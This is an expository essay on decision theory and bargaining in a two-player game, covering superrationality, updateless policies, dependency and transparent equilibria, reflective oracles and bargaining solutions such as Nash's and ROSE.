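- **The policy claim.** A rational agent keeps to the policy that looked best beforehand, even when it later learns something that makes another action look better.
- **The linkage claim.** A rational agent treats its choice as settling what similar reasoners choose and what accurate predictors expect.

Player One must accept both claims to carry out the coin toss that pays (4, 1). Suppose Player One accepts only the policy claim and treats Player Two's choice as fixed. If Player Two is going to pick Y, always playing C pays 6 and the toss pays 4, so Player One never adopts the toss.

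Suppose Player One accepts only the linkage claim, and expects Player Two to foresee whatever Player One decides. Before the toss, tossing yields 4, A yields 3 and always playing C yields 0, so Player One tosses. But if the coin lands on B, playing B yields 2 and switching to A yields 3, whatever Player Two has foreseen, so Player One switches. If Player Two foresees this too, Player Two will only ever face C, and picks X.

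Given both claims, Player One plays B when the coin selects it, because the policy of following the coin was worth 4 and the policy of switching to A only 1.5.

Player One can do even better by playing C just under two-thirds of the time if Player Two is classically rational and predicts policies accurately. This mixture gets Player One almost 14/3, as much as a leader who commits first can get. Player Two doesn't have to be updateless, because Y is the best reply to the policy that Player Two expects.

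Player Two needs the two claims only for improvements in which Player Two randomises, such as the one with payoffs (4, 1/3). When Player Two gets to move, they learn that Player One has passed up A, and X then looks better than Y. An updateless Player Two disregards this, because if they were the kind of player who picks X at that point, a Player One who predicts them accurately would have picked A.

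### Identical reasoners in a symmetric game

The linkage claim is strongest when the players reason identically and face identical choices. Hofstadter (1985), in *Metamagical Themas*, describes a one-shot prisoner's dilemma that he put to twenty friends by letter. Each sent in one move, which Hofstadter played against the other nineteen, with the usual payoffs in dollars. Each player would get $57 if everyone cooperated and $19 if everyone defected, while a lone defector would get $95.

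Hofstadter argued that if a problem has one rational answer, every rational player will reach it, just as two schoolchildren in different states will both find that 507 divided by 13 is 39. So either all of them cooperate or all of them defect. Each gets $57 if all cooperate and $19 if all defect, so each should cooperate. He called players superrational if they reason this way and count on each other to do so.

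The argument does not require one player's choice to cause another's. Hofstadter imagines that the others' answers are already on the table in sealed envelopes. A child who corrects 49 to 39 changes their mind about what the other envelopes contain, without supposing that the contents have changed. Likewise, a player who switches from defecting to cooperating should revise their opinion of what the envelopes contain.

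The comparison with arithmetic can also count against the argument. Nobody can choose what 507 divided by 13 is, and Gibbard's man with the prize money can't make his total $130 by deciding that it is. Symmetry shows that rational players will all do the same thing, but that would also be true if reason dictated defection. To get from symmetry to cooperation, a player has to treat the question of what reason dictates as still open and answer it by comparing the outcome when everyone cooperates with the outcome when everyone defects.

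A defender can reply that the question is open until the player has finished reasoning, because the conclusion depends on which considerations the player finds decisive. The sum of $58 and $67 doesn't depend on such judgments. For exact copies running through the same steps, this reply seems right to me in substance. One copy can't cooperate while the other defects, so a player who plans for that outcome is planning for something impossible. A classical theorist will agree about what will happen but still answer that the payoff from a move depends on what the move would cause. The remaining disagreement is about which comparison makes a choice rational.

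Hofstadter had hoped his friends would cooperate, but fourteen defected and six cooperated, so each defector got $43 and each cooperator $15. Some of the cooperators also had reasons other than the one he had hoped for. One had tossed a coin, and another didn't want a magazine to record him as a defector.

### Superrational players who randomise

Superrational players may do best by mixing. If both players in the prisoner's dilemma cooperate with the same probability *p*, Hofstadter calculates that each expects

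1 + 3*p* − *p*²

which is highest at *p* = 1, so they cooperate for certain. But suppose that a lone defector gets 10 instead of 5. The expected payoff becomes 1 + 8*p* − 6*p*², which peaks at *p* = 2/3. Each player then defects a third of the time and averages 3⅔, compared with 3 if both always cooperate and 1 in the Nash equilibrium.

Hofstadter's example of superrational mixing is a contest in which twenty people can each send a telegram to claim a billion dollars, but nobody gets anything unless exactly one person sends one. Their best shared policy is for each to send one with probability 1/20. Each then has about a 1.9% chance of winning, compared with zero if everyone or nobody sent a telegram.

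Someone who rolls the die and gets a result that means not sending a telegram might wonder why they shouldn't send one anyway. Hofstadter replies that a person who ignores a bad roll never really decided to abide by the die. He suggests that people who doubt their willpower imagine a button that rolls the die and acts on the result, though he thinks a superrational player wouldn't need it.

This is the policy claim, but his reply mostly defines what it means to decide and doesn't explain why abiding is rational. In the telegram contest, the linkage claim can supply a reason, because if this player would ignore a bad roll, so would the other nineteen, and a telegram would win nothing. This reason doesn't apply in Miller's game. When the coin lands on B, Player One can gain 1 by switching to A, and gives up that gain only because of the policy.

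Even exact copies can't always reach the frontier. If two copies win a prize only by making different moves, and nothing distinguishes their situations, reasoning alike guarantees that they lose unless they randomise. With a separate fair coin each, they win half the time. Applying the same approach to the symmetric games discussed earlier gives mixed results. (Battle of the Sexes counts as symmetric if we call the moves "my favourite" and "your favourite".)

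| Game | Symmetric Nash equilibrium | Best equal payoff from a signal that players may ignore | Superrational players | Best equal payoff on the frontier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Chicken, with 3 each for swerving | 2 | 8/3 | 3 | 3 |
| Battle of the Sexes | 2/3 | 3/2 | 3/4 | 3/2 |
| Two firms deciding whether to enter a market | 1 | 1 | 2 7/9 | 5 |

Superrational players get the best payoff that identical, independent mixtures allow. That payoff is on the frontier if the best outcome has both players making the same move. If the best outcome requires different moves, they also need a shared signal or some difference between their positions to reach it.

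### When the players have different roles

The players in Miller's game have different positions, so they could follow one plan that assigns each a different part. But the simple argument from symmetry no longer applies. Player One can't think, "If I play C, so will Player Two", because Player Two chooses between X and Y.

One commenter on Miller's post tried, half jokingly, to restore the symmetry by arguing that rationality is supposed to be a single procedure valid for everyone. On this view, a player's knowledge of their own position is an input to the procedure, not part of it. Since either player could be using the procedure, it should select the plan that is best on average across both positions.

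In Miller's table, that plan has Player One play C and Player Two pick Y. It averages 3 across the two seats, compared with 2.5 for the coin toss and 1.5 for the Nash equilibrium, but a Player Two who accepts this argument gets nothing.

But the two players' payoffs have no common unit, so this average depends on an arbitrary exchange rate. Suppose that one unit of Player Two's payoff is worth *w* units of Player One's. On the frontier, where Player One plays C with probability *q*, the total is

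2 + 2*w* + (4 − 2*w*)*q*

If *w* is below 2, the best plan is always to play C. If *w* is above 2, the best plan is always to play B, which gives Player One less than A does. If *w* is exactly 2, every point on the frontier is equally good. The one-procedure argument therefore never singles out a plan that makes both players better off than in equilibrium.

The argument works for a different pair of players. Suppose two copies of one person play the game, a coin decides which copy takes which seat, and the payoffs measure how much this person wants each result. The payoffs are then on the same scale, and each copy has an expected payoff of 3 from the plan in which Player One plays C and Player Two plays Y. The copy who becomes Player Two will want to switch to X, but according to the policy claim, it should stick to Y. Miller's players, however, know their seats from the start, and each cares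 only about their own payoff.

### How alike do they need to be?

Players in different roles can also do without a single procedure if each can predict the other well enough. Suppose Player One thinks that Player Two will pick Y with probability *r* if Player One adopts the coin toss, and with probability *s* if Player One adopts a policy of always playing C. Player One's expected payoff is then 1 + 3*r* from the toss, 3 from A, and 6*s* from C. Tossing is best when *r* is above 2/3 and *s* is below (1 + 3*r*)/6. If *r* is 0.9, for example, the expected payoff from the toss is 3.7, and *s* has to be below about 0.62.

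Player Two's requirement is similar. If Player Two thinks that a Player One who has passed up A is either tossing the coin or always playing C, Y is the better reply when the chance of the toss is above 2/3.

So the players don't have to be copies, but each needs to be fairly confident about the other. The commenter who proposed the coin toss thought Player Two might have more reason for confidence than players in other one-shot games. A classical player who expects a classical opponent picks A, so a Player Two who gets to move has learned that Player One isn't reasoning that way. But this evidence also fits a Player One who plays C every time, hoping that Player Two will trust them.

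Doubt can also reinforce itself. Hofstadter describes a dilemma in which twenty people can each press a button for a sure $100, or get $1,000 if nobody presses. Someone who wavers slightly realises that the others are probably wavering too, which is a reason to waver more. If the others decide independently, refraining is worthwhile as long as each of them has less than about an 11% chance of pressing. But a player who treats their own hesitation as evidence of everyone else's may soon estimate a higher chance than that, so the similarity that supports superrational cooperation also makes it easier for doubt to spread.

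### Treating each move as evidence

The philosopher Wolfgang Spohn developed the concept of dependency equilibrium for players whose choices depend on each other. It is a joint probability distribution over their moves in which every move a player might make has the highest expected payoff, given what that move indicates about the other player. The definition uses limits to handle moves with probability zero.

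In the prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation is a dependency equilibrium if each player takes their own cooperation as a sign that the other cooperates, and their own defection as a sign that the other defects. The concept allows efficient outcomes because it lets the players' choices depend on each other in whatever way the equilibrium requires. It doesn't guarantee efficient outcomes, because mutual defection is also a dependency equilibrium.

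It does not allow the coin toss in Miller's game. Two moves can both have positive probability only if they have the same expected payoff. B yields 2, while C yields 6 in the coin toss. No kind of dependence can justify playing B, because A yields 3 whatever choosing it indicates about Player Two.

Without B, Y pays Player Two nothing. Player Two can therefore play Y with positive probability only if X would also pay nothing, which means C and X never occur together. This leaves two kinds of dependency equilibrium. In the first, Player One plays A and the payoffs are (3, 0). In the second, Player One plays C, Player Two plays Y, and the payoffs are (6, 0). Player Two is willing to play Y in the second because playing X would be a sign that Player One had not played C. The second equilibrium is on the frontier, but only Player One gains from it.

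The coin toss reappears if we treat it as a single option, so that Player Two's move depends on Player One's policy and not on the move the coin selects. Player One can then believe that the toss goes with Y and that any greedier mixture goes with X. These beliefs satisfy Spohn's conditions because the toss as a whole yields 4. This is why a player who accepts only the linkage claim, and applies it to moves rather than to policies, doesn't reach the improvements that benefit both players.

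### Perfect prediction

*Perfect Prediction in Normal Form* (Fourny, 2017) extends superrationality to games where the players have different roles. In this theory, each player is rational and correctly predicts the others, and this would still have been true if someone had chosen differently. A player who considers deviating must therefore expect the others to have foreseen it.

He uses these assumptions to eliminate cells of the payoff table. He finds the highest payoff each player can guarantee with a single move, then deletes every cell that gives either player less than their guarantee. A player who foresaw such a result would have made the safe move instead. He then recalculates the guarantees from the remaining cells and repeats the process. If one cell survives, he calls it the Perfectly Transparent Equilibrium.

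In the prisoner's dilemma, each player can guarantee 1 by defecting, which rules out the two cells where one player cooperates alone. Cooperating now guarantees 3, which rules out mutual defection. The procedure needs no symmetry, and one of Fourny's example games shows it at work when the roles differ:

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 6, 8 | 1, 2 | 4, 4 |
| Centre | 3, 1 | 0, 7 | 2, 3 |
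| Bottom | 7, 0 | 8, 5 | 5, 6 |

Bottom strictly dominates the other rows, so the only Nash equilibrium is Bottom and Right, with payoffs of (5, 6). The first player can guarantee 5 and the second can guarantee 3. Eliminating the cells that pay either player less than this leaves those that pay (6, 8), (8, 5) and (5, 6). Among these cells, Top guarantees the first player 6 and Left guarantees the second player 8. Only Top and Left pays both players at least that much, and both prefer it to the Nash equilibrium.

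Fourny proves that at most one cell can survive, though sometimes none does, and that no other cell is better for everyone than the survivor. He assumes that the players use only pure strategies and are never indifferent between two outcomes.

Miller's game breaks the second assumption, because Player Two gets 0 in four of the six cells. Fourny suggests breaking ties by adding a little noise to the payoffs. In this game, the noise decides the result:

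- If Player Two slightly prefers CY to AX, the surviving cell is CY, which pays about (6, 0).
- If Player Two likes CY less than both AX and BX, Player One picks A, for about (3, 0).
- If Player Two ranks CY between the two, with AX on top, nothing survives.

No cell of the table gives both players a substantial gain, so none of these results can either. We could go beyond Fourny's theory and add the coin toss to the table as a fourth move for Player One. If CY also pays Player Two slightly less than 0, the procedure selects the toss and Y. Player One can guarantee 3, which removes every cell where Player Two answers B, C or the toss with X. Player Two can guarantee 0, which removes CY. Only A and the toss are left, and the toss pays more.

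But this result depends on which mixtures are in the table. If we add more, the procedure selects the one with the most C that still gives Player Two something, so Player One gets nearly all of the gain.

### Oracles that predict the players

Prediction is hard to define for two agents who are predicting each other, because each calculation seems to need the result of the other. Researchers have dealt with this by imagining a reflective oracle, a device that can tell whether a program's probability of giving a certain output is above or below a chosen threshold, even when that program consults the same oracle. When the probability exactly equals the threshold, the oracle may answer at random, which prevents contradictions.

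If both players use the oracle to predict each other and then best respond, they play a Nash equilibrium. A different program could query the oracle for both players' move probabilities and check whether some small shift by both would help both. If so, it makes its part of the shift. Because the oracle's prediction has to come true, two such programs can only settle on probabilities where no such shift exists. In the prisoner's dilemma, both players can always gain by cooperating slightly more, so the two programs end up at an efficient outcome.

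Such a program cooperates even with an opponent that always defects, unless its designer requires it to get at least its security level. In Miller's game, the programs can also get stuck at (3, 0), even though a larger change would help both players. If Player One is about to pick A and Player Two would pick Y less than half the time, small shifts towards C and Y make Player One worse off. The programs also need a shared source of randomness to reach frontiers that independent mixing can't.

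A reflective oracle often has several consistent ways to answer, and a cooperative oracle selects answers that are Pareto optimal among them. If each player in the prisoner's dilemma matches the other's probability of cooperating, every probability from 0 to 1 is consistent. The cooperative oracle selects 1, so both players are certain to cooperate.

Pareto optimality is too weak a requirement if everyone's preferences count. If a jailer wants both prisoners to serve long sentences, any improvement for them makes the jailer worse off, so every outcome is Pareto optimal. The theory therefore uses stratified Pareto optimality. An improvement for one player must not harm anyone whose actions or payoffs affect that player, but it may harm a spectator like the jailer.

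Oracles that satisfy a slightly weaker version of this condition always exist, and in ordinary games with finitely many players they satisfy the full condition. But they can select only outcomes that are consistent with how the players respond to each other. If Miller's players always make best responses, every consistent outcome gives payoffs of (3, 0), so the oracle cannot select a better one.

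Other ways of responding would give a cooperative oracle several consistent outcomes to choose from. Suppose Player One tosses the coin with the same probability that Player Two picks Y, and otherwise picks A. Player Two picks Y with twice the probability that Player One plays B. Any probability *t* of tossing the coin is then consistent, and the payoffs are 3 − 2*t* + 3*t*² for Player One and (*t* + *t*²)/2 for Player Two. Both are highest at *t* = 1, so the oracle selects the coin toss. But I chose these responses to produce that result, and similar ones would produce other points on the frontier. It is still an open question which way of responding an updateless agent should adopt.

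### Haggling in a repeated game

Infra-Bayesianism is a theory of learning for agents whose hypotheses can leave some of the world's behaviour unspecified. In one proposed application, two agents play the same game repeatedly. Each acts on whichever unrefuted hypothesis predicts the highest payoff for it. When play refutes that hypothesis, the agent switches to another, which may predict a lower payoff.

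Agents of this kind start with ambitious demands and gradually lower them, as in haggling. In a repeated version of Miller's game, Player One would begin by hoping for 6 in every round and Player Two by hoping for 2. The frontier doesn't allow both, so at least one of them will be disappointed and ask for less. They might settle into a cycle in which Player Two always picks Y and Player One alternates between B and C, for average payoffs of (4, 1). If one lowers their demands faster, the other will get more.

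Because the agents are optimistic, neither accepts a low payoff while a better one still seems possible, so their demands tend to come down to the frontier from above. But this argument is informal and covers only a simple setting in which hypotheses don't use probability. One agent may also end up with only its security level. With three players, two can settle for 2 each and leave the third with nothing, even when payoffs of 3, 3 and 1 are available.

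This approach doesn't help Miller's actual players, who meet only once and have no time to lower their demands.

### Ninety-nine cooperators and one defector

Even if similar agents would cooperate with each other, an agent unlike them might still do better. Yudkowsky (2016) discusses Dai's example of this problem in *99LDT x 1CDT oneshot PD tournament as arguable counterexample*. A hundred agents play a one-shot prisoner's dilemma against each other without seeing each other's code. Ninety-nine of them use logical decision theory, a family of theories that includes the updateless one. The other uses causal decision theory, in which only the effects of a choice count. The ninety-nine cooperate because they expect to make the same choice as each other, and the causal agent defects against them all.

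With the usual payoffs, each cooperator gets 98 × 3 = 294 and the defector gets 99 × 5 = 495. The cooperators still made the best choice available to them as a group, because each would have got 99 if they had all defected.

Yudkowsky gives two replies. The first is that causal decision theory doesn't deserve the credit. An agent with a slightly different logical theory would see that its choice was not tied to the others', so it would defect too and do just as well. It would also beat the causal agent in other problems that involve prediction.

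His second reply is that the contest is unfair because the agents face different consequences for the same act. He imagines that a powerful being bombed an orphanage two days ago if the logical agent's procedure would lead it to pick up a $20 bill. The logical agent leaves the money, and a causal agent takes it and wonders why the other didn't. Similarly, each logical agent in the tournament faces 98 opponents who will make the same choice it does, while the causal agent faces none.

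Yudkowsky concedes, however, that the example technically refutes the claim that logical agents do at least as well in every problem that causal agents would consider fair. He also grants that the tournament seems like a natural situation. *LDT (and everything else) can be irrational* goes further, arguing that no theorem could show logical decision theory to be always rational. In its example, an opponent gives in to a demand for $9 from a rock but not from a reasoning agent. A defender of logical decision theory can call this problem unfair too, because the opponent responds to what the agent is rather than what it does.

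The first reply doesn't fully reassure me. If a slightly different agent can profit by defecting, everyone in the tournament would like to be slightly different. In Miller's game, such an agent would be a Player One who resembles a trustworthy player closely enough that Player Two picks Y, but who always plays C and gets 6. Cooperation holds only if agents who notice this opportunity also expect the others to notice it and respond, and nothing in the tournament guarantees that they will.

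### Does choosing a policy settle the game?

Choosing a policy is a clear advantage against an opponent who makes the best reply to it. Player One can get almost 14/3 by doing so. If Player Two instead chooses the policy, and Player One predicts it and makes the best reply, Player Two can plan to pick Y only if B is at least, say, 2.9 times as likely as C. Player One then gets slightly more than 3 by meeting this condition, and Player Two gets almost 3/2.

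If both players choose policies this way, they are in a commitment race carried out in their reasoning, with each relying on the other to give way. If neither does, Player Two answers Player One's mixture with X, and each gets only about 2/3. They could try to choose policies for choosing policies, but the same conflict would arise at the next level.

A player's best policy depends on the other's policy, which depends in turn on what the other expects. Updateless decision theory does not say where those expectations should come from, and Nash equilibrium has the same gap when a game has several equilibria. A single decision-maker who is unsure about the weather does not face this problem, because they can still make the best choice given their probabilities.

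### Two different agents

The linkage claim is strongest for exact copies, and nobody has proved that it extends to all pairs of updateless agents. Two updateless agents may start with different probabilities, describe the game differently or stop reasoning at different points, in which case their choices might be only weakly related or not related at all. One commenter suspected that updateless players of Miller's game would always reach the Nash bargaining solution, a particular point on the frontier, but said he had no proof.

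*Buridan's ass in coordination games* considers players who have a common goal but each see a slightly different version of the payoffs. They can guarantee a nearly optimal result in every case if they share randomness, but not if they randomise independently. The difficulty arises near the point where the best option changes, because the small difference in what they see may lead them to choose different options.

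Miller's players can reach the frontier without shared randomness, but they would have a similar problem in deciding which mixture to aim for, and they also disagree about which is best. *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* separates these difficulties. Agents may be able to solve a collective action problem, in which they would all act on an agreed Pareto-optimal outcome, and still fail to solve a bargaining problem, in which each insists on a different one. Miller's game involves both problems, while the prisoner's dilemma is mainly a collective action problem, since equal players have an obvious outcome to aim for.

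Dai has become more doubtful about how much his theory settles. In 2023, he listed the success of causal agents among cooperators as an unsolved problem and wrote that game theory is generally more confusing for updateless agents than for causal ones.

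## Which point on the frontier would be chosen

Even if Miller's players can enforce a joint plan, they still have to choose one, and they rank the plans on the frontier in opposite orders. Game theorists call this a bargaining problem. They describe it by the payoff pairs the players could agree on and a disagreement point, the payoffs the players receive if they fail to agree. The natural disagreement point in Miller's game is the equilibrium payoff pair, (3, 0).

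In every plan on the frontier, Player Two picks Y and Player One mixes B and C, so the probability of B, *b*, identifies the plan. Player One gets 6 − 4*b* and Player Two gets 2*b*. Player One would rather disagree than accept a plan with *b* above 3/4.

| Proposal | Probability of B | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Largest total payoff | 0 | 6, 0 |
| Player One's best commitment | 1/3 | 14/3, 2/3 |
| Nash's bargaining solution | 3/8 | 9/2, 3/4 |
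| Yudkowsky's coin toss | 1/2 | 4, 1 |
| A sceptic's counterproposal | 7/10 | 16/5, 7/5 |
| Player Two's best policy | just under 3/4 | 3, 3/2 |

Yudkowsky proposed the coin toss in a comment on Miller's post, without explaining the even odds. The sceptic suggested playing B with probability 7/10 to make a point about arbitrariness. He admitted that 5/7 would work just as well, and that he had chosen 7/10 because it was easy to write as a decimal. Many plans leave both players better off than equilibrium, so this advantage alone isn't a reason to choose one of them over the others.

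### Nash's solution

Nash proposed the plan that maximises the product of the players' gains over the disagreement point. In Miller's game the gains are 3 − 4*b* and 2*b*, so the product is

6*b* − 8*b*²

This peaks at *b* = 3/8, where the payoffs are (9/2, 3/4) and the product is 9/8. The coin toss has a product of 1.

It isn't obvious why anyone should care about this product. Nash's justification, from 1950, was a proof that no other rule satisfies four conditions:

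- The chosen plan has no Pareto improvement.
- If the problem looks the same from both players' positions, they gain equally.
- Changing the unit or the zero point of a player's payoffs doesn't change the plan.
- Removing plans that the rule would not have chosen doesn't change the plan, as long as the disagreement point stays the same.

The proof is short for Miller's game. The third condition lets us measure each player's gain as a fraction of the most that player can gain, which is 3 for Player One and 3/2 for Player Two. The acceptable payoffs then form a triangle with corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1). This triangle is symmetric between the players, so each gains half of their maximum, which is 3/2 for Player One and 3/4 for Player Two. We need the fourth condition only to set aside plans that pay Player One less than 3.

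The economist Frederik Zeuthen had earlier suggested settling such disputes differently, by comparing how much risk of failure each player would tolerate. Suppose Player One asks for (9/2, 3/4), which is Nash's solution, and Player Two asks for (4, 1). Player One would rather hold out for 9/2 than accept 4 if the chance of ending up with 3 is below 1/3. Player Two would rather hold out for 1 than accept 3/4 if the chance of ending up with 0 is below 1/4. Zeuthen expected the player who tolerates less risk to give way, so here Player Two would concede. But if Player One asks for 14/3 while Player Two proposes Nash's solution, Player One tolerates a risk of up to 1/10 and Player Two up to 1/9, so Player One gives way. John Harsanyi later showed that concessions of this kind lead to Nash's solution.

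Squark, the commenter who suspected that updateless players always reach Nash's solution, found the same mixture for Miller's game but was unsure whether another pair of strategies might give a higher product of gains. No pair does, because Player One's gain plus twice Player Two's gain can't exceed 3. Under that limit, the product is largest when the two terms are equal, which means Player One gains 3/2 and Player Two gains 3/4.

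The conjecture remains unproved. Nash's conditions describe what a reasonable arbitrator might do, and nobody has derived them from updateless choice. An updateless Player One who expects Player Two to accept any plan that beats X will ask for almost 14/3. The players will reach Nash's solution only if each has a reason to expect the other to insist on it.

### Two other rules

Nash's fourth condition is the most disputed. In 1975, Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky replaced it with a requirement that a player should not lose when the available plans change in that player's favour. Their solution gives both players the same fraction of the most they could gain. In Miller's game that fraction is one half, so the payoffs are again (9/2, 3/4).

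The two solutions agree because the frontier is a straight line. Rescaling turns any such problem into the symmetric triangle, so every rule that meets Nash's first three conditions selects the midpoint. The players would also average (9/2, 3/4) if a coin toss decided who dictates the plan and the other player could walk away.

The solutions can differ if the frontier has a corner. Suppose Player One's machine can't pick B more than half the time, so the most Player Two can gain is 1. Nash's solution stays at *b* = 3/8, because the limit removes only plans that weren't chosen. Kalai and Smorodinsky's solution moves to *b* = 3/10, with payoffs of (4.8, 0.6), because Player Two's maximum gain is now smaller.

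Another rule gives both players equal gains. Setting 3 − 4*b* equal to 2*b* gives *b* = 1/2, so this rule selects Yudkowsky's coin toss, in which each player gains 1. But the rule treats a point of Player One's payoff as equal to a point of Player Two's, and their payoffs have no common unit.

### Changing Player Two's units

Multiplying all of Player Two's payoffs by 100 doesn't change the game, so it shouldn't change what the players do, but it does change which point some of the rules select.

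| Rule | Probability of B in Miller's table | Probability of B after multiplying |
|---|---|---|
| Largest total payoff | 0 | 1 |
| Player One's best commitment | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Nash, and Kalai and Smorodinsky | 3/8 | 3/8 |
| Equal gains | 1/2 | 1/68 |

Of the two rules that fail this test, maximising the total favours the player with the bigger numbers, while equalising gains works against that player, because a tiny chance of B is enough to match Player One's gain. In the original units, Player Two's payoff falls from 1 to about 0.03.

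Whether Yudkowsky's proposal would survive this change depends on the reason for it. Equal gains would no longer support it, but one can also defend the coin toss as giving each player their favourite cell on the frontier half the time, which doesn't depend on units. However, Player One has the option of picking A, and so would never agree to Player Two's favourite cell, which gives Player One only 2. Player Two can demand at most (3, 3/2), and the midpoint between that and (6, 0) is Nash's solution.

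The test also limits what an impartial observer can recommend. The pseudonymous writer Diffractor, in *Unifying Bargaining Notions (2/2)*, summarises a theorem of Harsanyi's about combining several people's preferences into one ranking. A ranking that agrees with them whenever they are unanimous must order the options by a weighted sum of their utilities. The theorem doesn't fix the weights, and in Miller's game the recommendation depends on them. As the one-procedure argument showed, the weighted sum is highest at one end of the frontier unless a point of Player Two's payoff counts for exactly two of Player One's, in which case it is the same for all the plans.

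That weight of 2 is the rate at which the players can trade payoffs along the frontier, since replacing C with B lowers Player One's payoff by 4 and raises Player Two's by 2. When gains are compared at this rate, Nash's solution gives both players the same gain, 3/2. Rescaling a player's payoffs changes the rate correspondingly, so the chosen plan doesn't change. But the rate describes only what the players can exchange. Player Two might be playing for pocket money or for their life, and an observer who cared about the difference would need a comparison that the table doesn't contain.

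### What would happen without an agreement?

The disagreement point affects the result even if the players never disagree. Without A, Miller's game would have a single equilibrium with payoffs of (2, 2/3), and Nash's solution would be (10/3, 4/3). The option of playing A raises Player One's payoff to 9/2, although Player One never uses it.

The disagreement point could be set at the players' equilibrium payoffs, set at their security levels, or derived from how they would resolve a direct conflict, as Esteban does in *A Theory of Agreements in the Shadow of Conflict*. In Miller's game, all three give (3, 0), because without an agreement the players would play the equilibrium, which gives each exactly their security level.

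In 1953, Nash let the players choose the disagreement point themselves. Each first commits to a threat, a strategy they must carry out if the talks fail, and then they settle on his bargaining solution. Suppose the threats would pay Player One *d*₁ and Player Two *d*₂. Player One then gets

(6 + *d*₁ − 2*d*₂) / 2

from the agreement, and Player Two gets the rest of what the frontier allows. Player One therefore wants a threat that makes *d*₁ − 2*d*₂ as high as possible, and Player Two wants it low.

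| | Player Two threatens X | Player Two threatens Y |
|---|---|---|
| Player One threatens A | 3 | 3 |
| Player One threatens B | 2 | −2 |
| Player One threatens C | −2 | 6 |

Player One can guarantee 3 by threatening A, and Player Two can keep that figure from exceeding 3 by threatening X, so the disagreement point is still (3, 0). Player Two has no effective threat because nothing Player Two does changes Player One's payoff from A.

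Suppose Player Two now has a button that destroys 1 of Player One's payoff, whatever moves the players make, and leaves Player Two's own payoff unchanged. Threatening to press it moves the disagreement point to (2, 0) and the agreement to (4, 1). A button that destroyed 3 would lower Player One's agreed payoff to 3, the same as in equilibrium, and raise Player Two's to 3/2. Even a button that reduced Player Two's payoff would help Player Two if it reduced Player One's by more than twice as much.

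### Bargaining without rewarding threats

Nash's model therefore gives people a reason to acquire such buttons. In *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions??*, Diffractor looks for "kinder fallback points" to replace the one that threats produce, and presents them as options worth exploring rather than as a solution. One candidate is a correlated equilibrium, which in Miller's game would again be (3, 0), with or without the button, as long as pressing it brings Player Two nothing and Player One treats it as separate from the choice of moves.

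The same author later proposed the ROSE value, short for random-order surplus extraction, in which chance decides who leads. The leader gets the most they could secure by committing to a mixture and paying the follower just enough to cooperate, assuming the follower would otherwise make a best response. The follower gets whatever else the frontier allows. The ROSE value is each player's average payoff over both orders.

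For Miller's game, we can use the frontier's rate of exchange for the payments. When Player One leads, the payoffs are (14/3, 2/3), the same as under Player One's best commitment. Player Two can secure 1/2 by leading, which leaves Player One with 5. The average of the two outcomes is (29/6, 7/12), or about (4.83, 0.58), with B played 7 times in 24. Player One does better than in Nash's solution because Player Two gains little from leading.

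The button has no effect on this value. Pressing it would lower Player One's payoff from cooperating and from refusing by the same amount, so it wouldn't make Player One willing to cooperate for less. A button that Player Two pressed only if Player One refused would be more effective, and the ROSE value is only partly protected against such conditional threats. It limits what a threat can gain, because a leader can't get more than the highest payoff they could have got in the game without being paid. If both players could make unlimited conditional threats, including threats that spoil A, each would get their favourite cell when leading. The average would be (4, 1), the same as Yudkowsky's coin toss.

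### When the players disagree about what is fair

Each of these rules is defensible, so two reasonable players may favor different ones. Suppose Player One thinks Nash's (9/2, 3/4) is fair and Player Two thinks (4, 1) is. If both insist, they get (3, 0). But if Player Two always gives in to avoid this, anyone who can predict that has a reason to adopt a self-serving idea of fairness.

In *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*, Yudkowsky (2013) suggested accepting an unfair bargain only if it leaves the other side worse off than your own fair bargain would have. His example is a four-round prisoner's dilemma in which the players get 12 each if both always cooperate and 8 each if both always defect. You think (12, 12) is fair, while the other player thinks you should get 11 and they should get 13. Both of you can accept (10, 11). The other player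 gets less than the 12 you offered, and you get less than the 11 they offered, so neither of you profits from holding out, but both of you still get more than the 8 from always defecting.

In a later version by Yudkowsky, Player Two accepts the unfair plan with a probability just low enough that Player One would have done better to offer the fair one. If Player Two accepts (9/2, 3/4) with probability *p*, and refusal leads to (3, 0), Player One expects 3 + 1.5*p*. This is less than the 4 Player One would get from the fair plan if *p* is below 2/3, so Player Two accepts slightly less than two times in three. Player Two would refuse a greedier demand more often.

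The calculation has to use gains over what Player One could get anyway. If Player Two compared total payoffs instead and accepted with probability 4 divided by 9/2, or 8/9, Player One would average 4⅓ and so would benefit from insisting.

In a comment on Yudkowsky's post, Stuart Armstrong proposed a way to waste less. Each player receives what the other thinks they should get, so Player One gets 4 and Player Two gets 3/4. The table compares the possible results, ignoring the tiny margins that make insisting strictly unprofitable.

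| How they settle the dispute | Payoffs |
|---|---|
| Player Two gives in | 9/2, 3/4 |
| Player One gives in | 4, 1 |
| Player Two accepts Player One's plan two times in three | 4, 1/2 |
| Player One accepts Player Two's plan three times in four | 15/4, 3/4 |
| Each gets what the other thinks fair | 4, 3/4 |
| Both always refuse | 3, 0 |

When Player Two refuses a third of the time, Player One gets no more than the coin toss would give, and Player Two gets only half of what the coin toss would give. Both would have been better off if Player Two had given in. The refusals make sense only as part of a policy that discourages such demands.

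Player Two can refuse at a smaller loss if Player One has already committed to the mixture and moved. On average, picking X instead of Y then lowers Player Two's payoff by only 1/8 and Player One's by 15/4. Player Two can therefore bring Player One's payoff below 4 by picking X with probability just over 2/15, and still get about 0.73. The two-thirds rule leads to a larger loss because it assumes that every refusal sends the players back to (3, 0).

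A different weakness of Armstrong's rule is that a player's idea of fairness affects only the other player's payoff, so nobody has a reason to be generous, and either could threaten to become stingier without losing anything. Other commenters on Yudkowsky's post suggested a small penalty to fix this. *Cooperative Oracles* formalizes the idea by having each player specify the set of outcomes in which they don't feel exploited, then choosing an outcome in the overlap that no other outcome in the overlap Pareto-improves on.

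In one of its examples, two players in a prisoner's dilemma could get 1 each by cooperating. Each thinks they deserve 1.1 and the other deserves 0.8, and lowers what they will allow the other by 0.1 for every point their own payoff falls short of 1.1. They end up with about 0.77 each. With the same penalty, Miller's players would get about (3.97, 0.70), which is close to Armstrong's result but includes a small loss for making an excessive demand.

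These rules depend on a prior idea of fairness. Yudkowsky acknowledges that payoffs have no natural common scale and assumes a "magical" solution to this. As with the driver who sometimes refuses to swerve for a committed opponent, a policy of refusal deters only players who learn of it before they settle on a demand.

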